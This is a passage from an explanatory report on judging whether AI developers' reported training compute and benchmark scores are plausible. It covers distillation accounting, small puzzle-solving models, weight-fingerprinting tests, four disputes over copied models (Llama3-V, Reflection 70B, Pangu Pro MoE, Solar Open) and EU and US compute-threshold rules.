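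total compute ≈ 6 × *N*ₛ × *D*ₛ + 2 × *N*ₜ × *D*ₛ + 6 × *N*ₜ × *D*ₜ

*N*ₛ and *D*ₛ are the student's parameters and training tokens, and *N*ₜ and *D*ₜ are the teacher's. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher on the student's text, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose a student model with 3 billion parameters is trained on 1 trillion tokens, and its teacher has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens.

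| What the total covers | FLOP | Multiple of student training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10²² | 1 |
| The same, plus running the teacher | 7.8 × 10²² | 4.3 |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 9.8 × 10²³ | 54 |

A developer that reported only the first line would omit 98% of the compute. If ten students split the teacher's compute equally, each one's total would be about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 9 times the compute for its own training. Generating 100 billion tokens of synthetic text with the teacher would add about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third as much as training the student.

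Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. When they counted the teacher's training in the budget, a student always had a higher loss than a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way with the same total compute. Distillation saved compute only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and even then ordinary training caught up given enough data or compute.

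The checker can test whether distillation explains a high score by asking for the teacher's size, its training tokens and how the student used the teacher, then adding the teacher's compute to the student's. If distillation is the explanation, the model should no longer look unusually efficient. If it still does, something else is probably contributing. This inference is strongest for the kind of distillation Busbridge and colleagues studied. Their law predicts loss on ordinary web text, so it may not apply to s1, which learned from written reasoning and improved mainly on difficult problems.

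The choice of teacher also matters. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student could get worse if its teacher was too far ahead of it, so a developer can't explain every high score by naming a very large teacher.

### More computation when the model answers

The last row of the s1 results involved no extra training. Whenever the model tried to stop reasoning, the researchers blocked the marker that ends its reasoning and added the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work. This raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The gains levelled off after about six interventions.

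Letting a model look things up can have a larger effect. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* tested models that could retrieve passages from their own pre-training data while answering. Averaged over five model sizes, they did as well on MMLU as models without retrieval that had used 4.9 times as much training compute.

A checker can identify these effects by limiting the length of the reasoning, turning off search and allowing only one answer per question, and testing the comparison models in the same way. A lead on mathematics but not on factual questions also suggests test-time compute or reasoning training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examined 14 reasoning models at different reasoning lengths and found that longer reasoning was not yet effective for questions that depend on knowledge. There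 are exceptions, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did far better on obscure factual questions when it reasoned first.

Model size also limits scores on some benchmarks more than others. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best models with 13 billion parameters can now reach about 94% on MATH Level 5 but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. A very high mathematics score from a small model is therefore weak evidence that its developer misreported its size or compute, but an equally high score on MMLU-Pro would be much harder to explain.

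### Very small models trained for one kind of puzzle

The most extreme results come from models that do only one kind of task. In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. Sapient reported that the model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 tasks. Many far larger language models score lower on this test. Each of its tasks shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

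ARC Prize, which runs the test, repeated the experiment with hidden tasks. Its paper *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32% of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% of 120 tasks from the harder ARC-AGI-2. With 100 tasks, the true ARC-AGI-1 rate could be from about 24% to 42%, and the hidden tasks may not be exactly as hard as the public ones. ARC Prize would have expected about 10% or less if the model had merely overfitted to the public tasks, so it considered the result real and impressive for such a small model.

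It then changed one part of the system at a time to find the cause:

- An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 points of HRM, so the design that Sapient had emphasised contributed little.
- Feeding the model's answer back in for a single round of refinement raised the score by 13 points. Going from one pass to eight doubled it.
- Training only on the example pairs from the 400 tasks in the evaluation set still gave 31%, compared with 41% when the model also trained on 560 other tasks.

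Most of the score therefore came from learning the rules of the particular tasks in the test. HRM wasn't trained on the answers it had to produce, so this wasn't contamination in the usual sense. But it recognises each task by an identification code, so it can attempt only tasks whose examples were in its training data, whereas a general language model can try a new puzzle without further training.

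The refinement result also suggests that test-time compute doesn't fully explain the score. Training with up to 16 rounds of refinement raised the model's score by more than 15 points even when it answered in a single pass. A checker who limited only the compute at answering time would have missed much of the cause.

A smaller model soon outperformed HRM. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network that repeatedly improves its answer. This Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, lists *Less is More* as the first-place paper.

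Parameter count is a poor guide to the compute such a model uses. In the version of TRM for Sudoku, each improvement step runs the network 21 times, and only the last seven runs include a backward pass. A forward pass alone takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a forward and backward pass together take about six. Each training step therefore takes 14 × 2 + 7 × 6 = 70 operations per parameter for each token, so the standard estimate of six would be too low by a factor of about 12. The model takes 16 steps to answer, so it runs the network 336 times.

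Outsiders still disagree about which parts of TRM matter. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, wrote that it was unclear how much of the model's performance came from the design, from test-time compute or from assumptions specific to the task. Among other things, they examined the practice of having the released model answer many altered versions of a puzzle and taking a majority vote.

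The best follow-up test is to see whether the model can do tasks whose examples it hasn't trained on. For HRM, withholding those examples removes the ability being tested. *How to Train Your HRM* explains that every task involves a new rule, so the model has to train on the evaluation tasks at test time. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-1 run took 9 hours and cost $148.50 for training and answering combined, so a separate figure for training compute is hard to define.

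Any held-out set must also be large enough to give a clear result. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) kept ten tasks out of pre-training, which were too few to measure the effect of later training.

### When an accurate compute figure still misleads

Distillation is the most serious case because the omission concerns compute itself. A developer that reports only the student's training may be following an accepted counting rule, but readers will overestimate how efficient its methods are unless it also names the teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues avoided this by stating where the reasoning examples came from and releasing them. Describing s1 as a reasoning model that cost $14 to create would mislead readers, even though the figure is true, because it leaves out the cost of training the teacher.

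If test questions leaked into the training data, the compute report can be complete, but the score no longer measures what readers think it does. This is an honest mistake if the developer doesn't know about the leak, but a developer that knows and publishes the score without a warning has misled its readers about the result.

A comparison is misleading if one model used extra test-time compute to reason at length, search or vote over many answers, the others answered once, and the developer doesn't mention the difference. Comparing a narrow model with a general one is also misleading if the developer doesn't mention that difference. Sapient accurately reported its narrow model's parameter count, but that doesn't show that a 27-million-parameter model could replace a general language model.

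Ordinary practice for a test is the least troubling of these reasons, since it is widespread and the developer can include all the compute used for it in the reported total. It becomes misleading if the developer presents the extra points as evidence of a more efficient way to train models in general.

Several of these causes can affect the same model. S1 was trained on a teacher model's outputs and on old AIME problems, and it scored higher when it reasoned for longer. Its developers removed training examples that shared eight-word sequences with the test questions, but such a filter can miss paraphrases. A checker who finds one honest cause should measure how much of the gap it explains, because under-reporting could still account for the rest.

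## Four disputed claims and how they were investigated

A developer can also make a model look efficient by starting from another company's model and claiming to have trained its own from scratch. The reported compute then omits what was used to train the original, much as a distilled model's total can omit the teacher's compute. Three public disputes between 2024 and 2026 concerned hidden reuse of this kind. In a fourth, the developer named the model it had started from, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the new model's scores.

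### Llama3-V

In May 2024, three students announced Llama3-V, a model that reads images as well as text. According to TechNode, they said $500 was enough to train a model that surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4V.

The arithmetic alone gave little reason to doubt the $500 price. At $2 an hour, $500 pays for 250 GPU-hours. On H100s at 40% utilisation, that is about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 7 billion tokens. A team might well teach an existing language model to read images with that much training, and it was clear from this model's name that it had started from Meta's Llama 3.

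The first suspicions about Llama3-V came from its code. In a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called pzc163 accused the project of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The two models had the same structure and configuration file, apart from renamed variables. Llama3-V's tokeniser also included special tokens that the MiniCPM team had created for its own model.

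The students replied that their tokeniser came from an older model, MiniCPM-V 2. But MiniCPM-V 2 had a different tokeniser file and came out before Llama 3, whose tokeniser was the basis of the disputed one. According to pzc163, the students also deleted the question from their project page.

Shared code doesn't prove shared weights, because anyone can use published code to train a new model. MiniCPM's developers therefore examined the weights and found that Llama3-V's ran correctly in MiniCPM's own program once the parameter names matched. They then tested an unannounced skill, reading characters on bamboo slips from China's Warring States period. They had labelled the training images themselves and never released them.

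They showed about 1,000 of these images to several models built on Llama 3. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer for 87% of the images, and no other pair of models agreed on any. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, with 182 images in both groups. If the errors had been independent, only about 46 would have overlapped.

Some characters are hard for any model, so two models could innocently make errors on the same images. Identical wrong answers are harder to explain. If there were exactly 1,000 images, both models were right on 752 of them, so about 118 of their 870 identical answers must have been the same mistake.

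The direct evidence about the weights was less exact. MiniCPM's developers followed another user's instructions to make a "noisy" version of their model, and its results on the bamboo test were nearly identical to Llama3-V's. But they said only that Llama3-V was "somewhat similar" to a noisy version of MiniCPM, and they ended that sentence with a question mark.

MiniCPM's developers had an interest in the outcome, and they ran the bamboo test on images that nobody else had. But they uploaded a copy of Llama3-V's weights for others to examine. In early June, two of the students, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, withdrew the model and apologised for failing to verify its originality. They said the third student, Mustafa Aljadery, had written the code. Yicai reports that the two had asked him for the training code and proof of originality and received no response.

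### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B and called it the world's top open-source model. He said he had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on synthetic data from Glaive AI, a start-up he had invested in. The data was supposed to teach the model to check its own reasoning before answering.

Some researchers distrusted Shumer's scores immediately, according to Air Street Press, an investor's commentary. Shumer had reported over 99% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 55.3% on GPQA. Epoch AI had measured 45% for Llama 3.1 70B on GPQA Diamond. If the two GPQA scores are comparable, a gain of this size would normally take about seven times as much training compute under the 12-point rule.

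That was a good reason to test the model, but it didn't prove the scores false. A few months later, s1's developers raised a model's GPQA Diamond score by 7.6 points with 26 minutes of fine-tuning.

Anyone could download Reflection's weights, so outsiders soon tested it. On 7 September, the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis found that Reflection did worse than Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was supposed to improve on. Shumer said the upload had gone wrong and mixed the weights of several models. He gave the evaluator private access to what he said was the correct version. That version did better but still fell short of the claimed scores, and Artificial Analysis warned that it couldn't verify which model it was testing.

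Other users reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and concluded that the answers came from Anthropic's Claude. As this news spread, the model behind the interface seemed to change to GPT-4o, then GPT-4o mini, then a Llama model. OpenRouter withdrew access. IBM reports that Shumer apologised on 10 September, saying "I got ahead of myself". Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* says that Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, also admitted that the published scores weren't reproducible.

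VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) describes a fuller account that Chaudhary gave in early October. He released the weights, training data, training scripts and evaluation code. He said a bug in how the evaluation program handled responses from an outside service had inflated some scores.

| Test | First reported | Revised | Change (points) |
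|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 |
| IFEval | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 |
| GPQA | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| MMLU | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 |

Chaudhary said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic had hosted the model, objected that at least four had changed. The disagreement depends on how close a score must be to the original to count as reproduced, since two of the four scores fell by 2.5 points or less. The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that Shumer, who was still running his own tests, conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported".

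The bug doesn't explain the answers that seemed to come from Claude. Chaudhary said he could reproduce some of this behaviour, but he denied that the service had ever used Claude. He said it had run on Glaive's own computers and that Shumer had no access to them. A Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model to behave this way. Another found the phrase "as an AI language model" many times in the training data, which suggested that ChatGPT had written much of it.

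Weights released in October can't show which model answered questions in September. Glaive's server records might have shown this, but outsiders had only Chaudhary's account, so this part of the dispute remains unresolved.

### Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. It said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips, and it reported 13 trillion training tokens in its documentation.

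Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Its paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argued that Huawei had "upcycled" the smaller model, meaning copied its weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model and continued training.

If this is true, Huawei left out the compute that Alibaba had used. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, about as many as Alibaba used for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, takes roughly 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pangu uses 16 billion parameters for each token, so training it on Huawei's own 13 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total would be 2.2 times Huawei's share, but by the 12-point rule that adds only about 4 points on GPQA Diamond, so test scores could easily have failed to reveal the omission.

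HonestAGI compared the weights instead. Each layer of these models has four matrices for attention, called query, key, value and output. The method works as follows:

1. Calculate the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, which measures how widely they are spread.
2. List the results in order of layer, which gives four sequences for each model.
3. Rescale each sequence to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.
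4. Calculate the correlation between the matching sequences of two models. A correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.

The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, with 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. Most pairs among the twelve models tested had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also gave very similar curves for models with a known common origin, including one that Alibaba had openly upcycled from its own smaller model.

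The result isn't conclusive, because models with no common weights often had correlations well above zero, and pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Yoon and colleagues attribute the variation within the family to shared infrastructure and methods, so 0.927 is only slightly above what they would accept without suspecting a copy. dev.ua reports that critics made a similar objection and said the paper cited studies that don't exist. The paper also gives Pangu's training text as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another.

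The method did better in later tests. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared five ways of detecting shared weights on a benchmark of models with known origins. HonestAGI's measure was right 99.6% of the time. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, it identified 99.2% of the related ones. But the benchmark has no models made by enlarging smaller ones, as HonestAGI accused Huawei of doing. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that the measure partly saturates for models in the same series, so interpreting a high value requires a comparison with similar models.

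### How weights can reveal a model's origin

Zhang and Goldstein developed a stricter test, based on the random numbers that every new model starts from. Many arrangements of a model's parameters produce exactly the same answers. For example, a developer could reorder the numbers that represent each token, as long as every layer used the new order. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the answers, so it is unlikely to move a model from one equivalent arrangement to another, and traces of the random starting point should survive. Tong et al. also report in *SeedPrints* that these traces last through large-scale training and later adaptation.

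The test compares the tables that two models use to convert tokens into lists of *n* numbers. It finds the rotation that best turns one table into the other, then measures how close this rotation is to a simple reordering of the columns. The result is a score *c*, which is at most *n*. For unrelated models, the probability of a score at least this high is roughly:

*p* ≤ *n*! × e^(−*c*²/2)

The factor *n*! (1 × 2 × 3 × … × *n*) allows for the number of possible orders, because with so many to choose from, one will always fit fairly well by chance. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, *n* is 896, and the result is meaningful only if *c* exceeds about 102.

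Zhang and Goldstein tried to hide that model's origin. They gave it a different tokeniser, replaced its whole token table with zeros and trained it on 12 billion more tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens, *c* was 94.5, too low to show a connection. By the end of training, *c* was 325.9 and *p* was about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶, because the remaining layers had pushed the new table back towards the old arrangement.

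They also trained small models from two different random starting points on the same data and found no significant match between them. Similar training data is therefore much less likely to produce a false match with this method than with HonestAGI's. The method could still miss some more complicated rearrangements of the weights, and it can't show which of two related models came first.

Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE among 25 models for further comparison and put it in a category of its own, "models of unclear origin". They say their method can provide evidence of copying but isn't designed for making direct accusations.

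### The insider's account and Huawei's reply

On 6 July, someone who claimed to work on the Pangu team published a long account in Chinese, *盘古之殇* ("The Sorrow of Pangu") (hw-whistleblower, 2025). It accuses a group within Huawei of repeatedly presenting other companies' models as its own.

The account includes an informal plausibility check of an earlier model, called 135B V2. The group reportedly said it had adapted an older Pangu model and raised its scores by about 10 points on average with only a few hundred billion training tokens. According to the account, the older model had already needed at least 1 trillion tokens just to adjust to a new tokeniser. Another 500 billion would have increased its total compute by at most half, which corresponds to about 2 points on the GPQA Diamond trend.

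A 10-point gain was therefore suspicious, although the account doesn't name the tests, and practice on similar questions can raise some scores by that much. The model's files provided stronger evidence. The new model had 82 layers, down from 107 in the old one. Many of its parameters had almost the same distribution as those of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B, and the name "Qwen" still appeared in the code.

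The writer says the group claimed internally that it had made Pangu Pro MoE by enlarging its own 7-billion-parameter model, which would already contradict Huawei's statement that it trained the model from scratch. The writer says the model was actually based on Qwen2.5-14B, and that it caught up with an established 38-billion-parameter Pangu model within days of starting training.

The writer also claims that the group used so much compute to disguise the model's origin that it could have trained a comparable model from scratch. If so, Huawei could have accurately reported the compute of its own run and still misled readers about where the model came from.

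These claims are hard to check because the writer is anonymous, relies partly on what colleagues said, and provides no internal records, citing fear of being identified. The writer also concedes that HonestAGI's analysis may not be strong enough. But the writer insists that another large model, Pangu Ultra, really was trained from scratch, so the account isn't a blanket attack on Huawei. Many of its details are also specific enough for Huawei's staff to confirm or deny.

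Huawei had already replied to HonestAGI on 5 July, when its Noah's Ark Lab said that Pangu Pro MoE was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. The denial covers the central charge about that model, but it came a day before the insider's account and so doesn't address the details of that account or the accusation about 135B V2.

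HonestAGI had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei said it had used open-source code and labelled it as the licence requires (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*). That is a reasonable explanation, since a notice in the code does not show where the weights came from. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July.

HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, but The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy remained. DigiTimes later reported that the lab's director had resigned and that this had revived interest in the dispute. The resignation isn't evidence for either side. Whether Pangu Pro MoE began as a Qwen model remains unresolved, and the best evidence would be Huawei's training records from the start of the run.

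### Upstage's Solar Open 100B

The South Korean company Upstage did publish such records when it faced a similar accusation. It was one of five teams in a government project to develop AI models from scratch, which was about to eliminate one team. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seokhyeon, the head of another Korean AI start-up, said that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that his main evidence was that certain parameters of the two models were 96.8% similar.

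Someone could dispute Upstage's claim to have trained Solar Open from scratch without thinking the model was too good for its compute. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists 12 billion active parameters, about 20 trillion tokens, 480 Nvidia B200 chips and a target training time of three months. Training would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in 90 days, each chip would need to average about 390 trillion FLOP/s, or 17% of its 16-bit peak. The reported chips were therefore enough to train the model from scratch, though this doesn't prove that Upstage did so.

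Ko had compared the LayerNorm parameters, which adjust the strength of the signals passing through each layer. Developers usually start all of these at 1, and training changes them by different amounts. He measured their similarity with the cosine:

cosine similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists of parameters, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. Two lists of positive numbers close to 1 have a high cosine similarity even if their variations are unrelated. Take these two short lists:

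- *a* = 1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8
- *b* = 1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8

The two lists have a cosine similarity of 4.00 ÷ 4.16, or 96%. But their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, is zero. Knowing whether a number in the first list is high or low doesn't help predict the matching number in the second.

The same applies to long lists. If two unrelated lists have the same average *m* and standard deviation *s*, their cosine similarity will be about 1/(1 + (*s*/*m*)²). They will therefore reach a similarity of 96.8% if the standard deviation of their parameters is about 18% of the average. Upstage repeated the comparison with the Pearson correlation and found that the patterns of Solar Open and other models didn't match, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. HonestAGI had used the Pearson correlation for Pangu, so the Pangu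 result doesn't have this particular fault.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sunghoon, presented the company's defence on 2 January to about 70 people from industry and government, with a live broadcast on YouTube. According to Digital Today, he said the LayerNorm parameters made up only about 0.0004% of the model. The published design supports this figure. Each of the 48 layers has two sets of 4,096 LayerNorm parameters, and there is one more set at the end, for a total of 397,312 out of 102.6 billion parameters.

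But Kim went too far in saying this showed that the other 99.9996% of the model was completely different, because Ko's LayerNorm comparison provided no information about the rest.

Kim also said the two models' tokenisers shared only about 80,000 tokens, or 41% of Solar Open's 196,000, while related tokenisers usually share over 70%. This is good evidence that Upstage made its own tokeniser, but weaker evidence that it didn't copy the weights, because a developer can change a copied model's tokeniser, as Zhang and Goldstein did in their experiment.

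### What training records can show

The most important part of Upstage's defence was its training log, which records the loss as training proceeds, and its checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during the run. A model that starts from random numbers gives every token about the same probability, so with Solar Open's vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, its first recorded loss should be about ln(196,608), or 12.2. A copied model with its original tokeniser would start with a far lower loss because it could already predict text.

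A new tokeniser could also make a copied model's loss start high, but the loss should then fall unusually fast as the model regained its earlier abilities. Another test is to compare early checkpoints with GLM-4.5-Air. If Upstage had started from that model, its earliest checkpoints should resemble it most closely, because further training would change the weights.

According to press reports, Upstage disclosed the full training record to show that it had trained the model from scratch, but the reports don't include the loss values. The developer also controls the log and could easily invent a smooth series of numbers. It would be much harder to fake a series of working checkpoints that match those numbers, because outsiders can run each checkpoint and measure its loss. Cryptographic proofs of training would tie such records more firmly to the actual computation.

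Before the dispute ended, Ko deleted his original report and said that the similar distributions of the two models' token tables came from nearly identical structures and training code. He now accused Upstage of using most of Zhipu AI's training code without crediting the source. Kim replied that the large developers don't publish their training code, so Upstage couldn't have copied it. Upstage did correct the licence wording for some published code it had adapted to run the finished model.

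On 3 January, Ko apologised to Kim and others. He said he had wanted to raise the matter quickly because of its national importance, and had done so before checking further. A machine-learning researcher at the Korean company Kakao had also concluded that Solar Open didn't derive from GLM-4.5-Air. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, describes the dispute as ending with an apology and technical verification.

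Some similarity between the models was deliberate. Upstage wrote in its technical report, dated two days after the apology, that it kept its arrangement of experts close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b because these designs had worked. Borrowing a published design lets a developer run fewer experiments, but it doesn't transfer any of the original model's training.

Upstage later reported in its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) that the new model began with 5.69 billion parameters from the first Solar Open model. With 15 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the new run took about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Including all the compute for the first model would make the total about 2.6 times as large. Since Upstage disclosed the reuse, a checker can choose which total to compare with other models.

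### How the four cases compare

| Model | First public suspicion | Most important evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V | Matching code and tokeniser | Identical answers, including mistakes, on unpublished images | Two of the three developers apologised and withdrew it |
| Reflection 70B | Scores that looked too high | Independent tests of the released weights | The developer conceded that it missed the reported scores; the origin of the API's answers remains disputed |
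| Pangu Pro MoE | Similar patterns in the weights | The weight comparison and an anonymous account | Huawei denied copying; unresolved |
| Solar Open 100B | Similar LayerNorm parameters | Training records and a better weight comparison | The accuser apologised |

Reflection 70B is the only case in which implausible results were the first public lead. The insider's account suggests that implausible results could also have alerted Huawei's staff to a problem with 135B V2, but leaders had assumed that the gain came from a new method. An outsider would have found the problem harder to notice because the small amount of extra training was internal information.

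Reflection also differs from the others because its released weights performed worse than claimed, so retesting was enough to cast serious doubt on the scores. The other disputes were about where a model's ability came from. Retesting can't settle that, because a copied model can be just as good as the original.

To judge whether a similarity is evidence of copying, a checker has to know how similar unrelated models are. On the bamboo images, other pairs of models never gave the same answer, so 87% agreement was highly unusual. HonestAGI's correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence because other pairs often reached 0.7 and some related Qwen models reached 0.9. The 96.8% figure for Solar Open was very weak evidence of copying because unrelated LayerNorm parameters can easily produce it.

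Upstage showed its records the day after the accusation, which left little time to invent a series of checkpoints. Chaudhary released Reflection's files after about a month, and sceptics could reasonably ask whether they were the files he had used in September. A developer can answer such a charge quickly if it saves its logs and early checkpoints during training. Without them, even an honest developer may be unable to prove where its model came from.

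## What a regulator could learn from the check

A plausibility check can help a regulator decide which developers to question. The regulator can order a developer to hand over records and can fine it for a false answer, whereas the rivals and volunteers in the disputes over copied models had to work with whatever the developer released.

### The EU's rules on compute figures

The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Five articles of the AI Act make a compute figure important:

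- Article 51: The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.
- Article 52: The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and supply evidence.
- Article 53: Developers must keep technical documentation and hand it over on request.
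- Article 91: The Commission can demand documents and further information.
- Article 101: The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

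artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lists compute, training time, training data and energy use among the things the documentation must cover, which is nearly everything the arithmetic checks need. But a developer that doesn't know its energy use may calculate it from its computing resources, and such a figure can't confirm the compute, as with IBM's Granite.

The Act also exempts openly licensed models with public weights from the documentation duty, unless they pose systemic risk. If the developer of such a model falsely reported less than 10²⁵ FLOP, it would avoid both the systemic-risk duties and the duty to document the figures that might reveal the false report.

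The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). But the text published by the Council of the EU (2026) does not change the five articles above.

The Commission itself can change the 10²⁵ threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note made reviewing the threshold one of the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission hadn't committed to an update and that tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

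The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One covered safety, security and outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training content. In that description, neither group focused on training compute.

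The office also has few people to follow up suspicious figures. According to *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news report in Dagens PS, the office has about 145 staff, perhaps 35 of whom oversee the most capable models, and the work will probably need more than 150.

### California and New York

The two US state laws have thresholds ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

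New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the state has since amended it to follow California's law more closely. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law requires developers to publish their training compute, so a state regulator may have no figure to check. A developer that had secretly crossed the threshold could act as if the law didn't apply to it. The regulator would then have to estimate compute from the model's scores, which is especially hard at this scale because few models with known compute are available for comparison.

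### Two estimates from every developer

The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned a study of how regulators could verify reported compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that every developer report two estimates, one based on its hardware and one based on the number of model parameters and training tokens. If the developer reports honestly, the two estimates differ by up to a factor of 2. A difference of more than a factor of 10 would be implausible, and the researchers would treat it as evidence that the developer had broken the rules.

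A regulator could set a stricter threshold than a factor of 10 when the estimate from parameters and tokens is higher than the hardware estimate. Suppose the first estimate is four times the second, and the developer says its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. The chips would have had to run at 160% of their peak speed, which is impossible.

The opposite mismatch is easier to explain. If the hardware estimate is ten times the estimate from the parameter formula, the arithmetic that formula counts would have used only about 4% of the chips' peak speed. That is very low, but the chips may also have been generating practice answers for the model, which the formula doesn't count.

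For a closer check, Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator ask the developer to justify each estimate in more detail, including the numbers behind it. They add that the regulator could calculate a third estimate from electricity use.

Erben and colleagues concede that comparing disclosed figures can't detect fraudulent reporting. All the figures come from the developer, and verifying them directly would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware. The normal twofold difference also makes it hard to tell a small fraud from an ordinary estimation error.

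Their proposal on timing could help more than they claim. They want developers to notify the Commission a few weeks before training starts, when it ends, and when the model is final. The early notice would give the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the planned duration and the basic design. The developer would have to file this before it knew how well the model would score, which would make it harder to choose a convenient compute total later. Plans can change for honest reasons, but the developer would have to explain the change.

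### The counting rule comes first

A regulator also has to decide what the compute total includes. Erben and colleagues would leave out abandoned experiments, the training of teacher models and the generation of reusable synthetic data. But an explanatory passage in the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so the Commission may not be free to leave it out.

Their rule for combined models, which counts only the largest component model, could produce especially large differences. If a developer built a mixture-of-experts model out of ten existing models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the total under this rule would be 10²⁵ FLOP plus any further training, although the ten models together took 10²⁶ FLOP. They admit that developers could hide compute this way and suggest counting every component model if the practice spreads.

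A model built this way might perform much better than you would expect from its official total, even though its developer followed the rule exactly. A regulator that compares scores with compute should therefore ask for an itemised total and calculate it the same way for every model.

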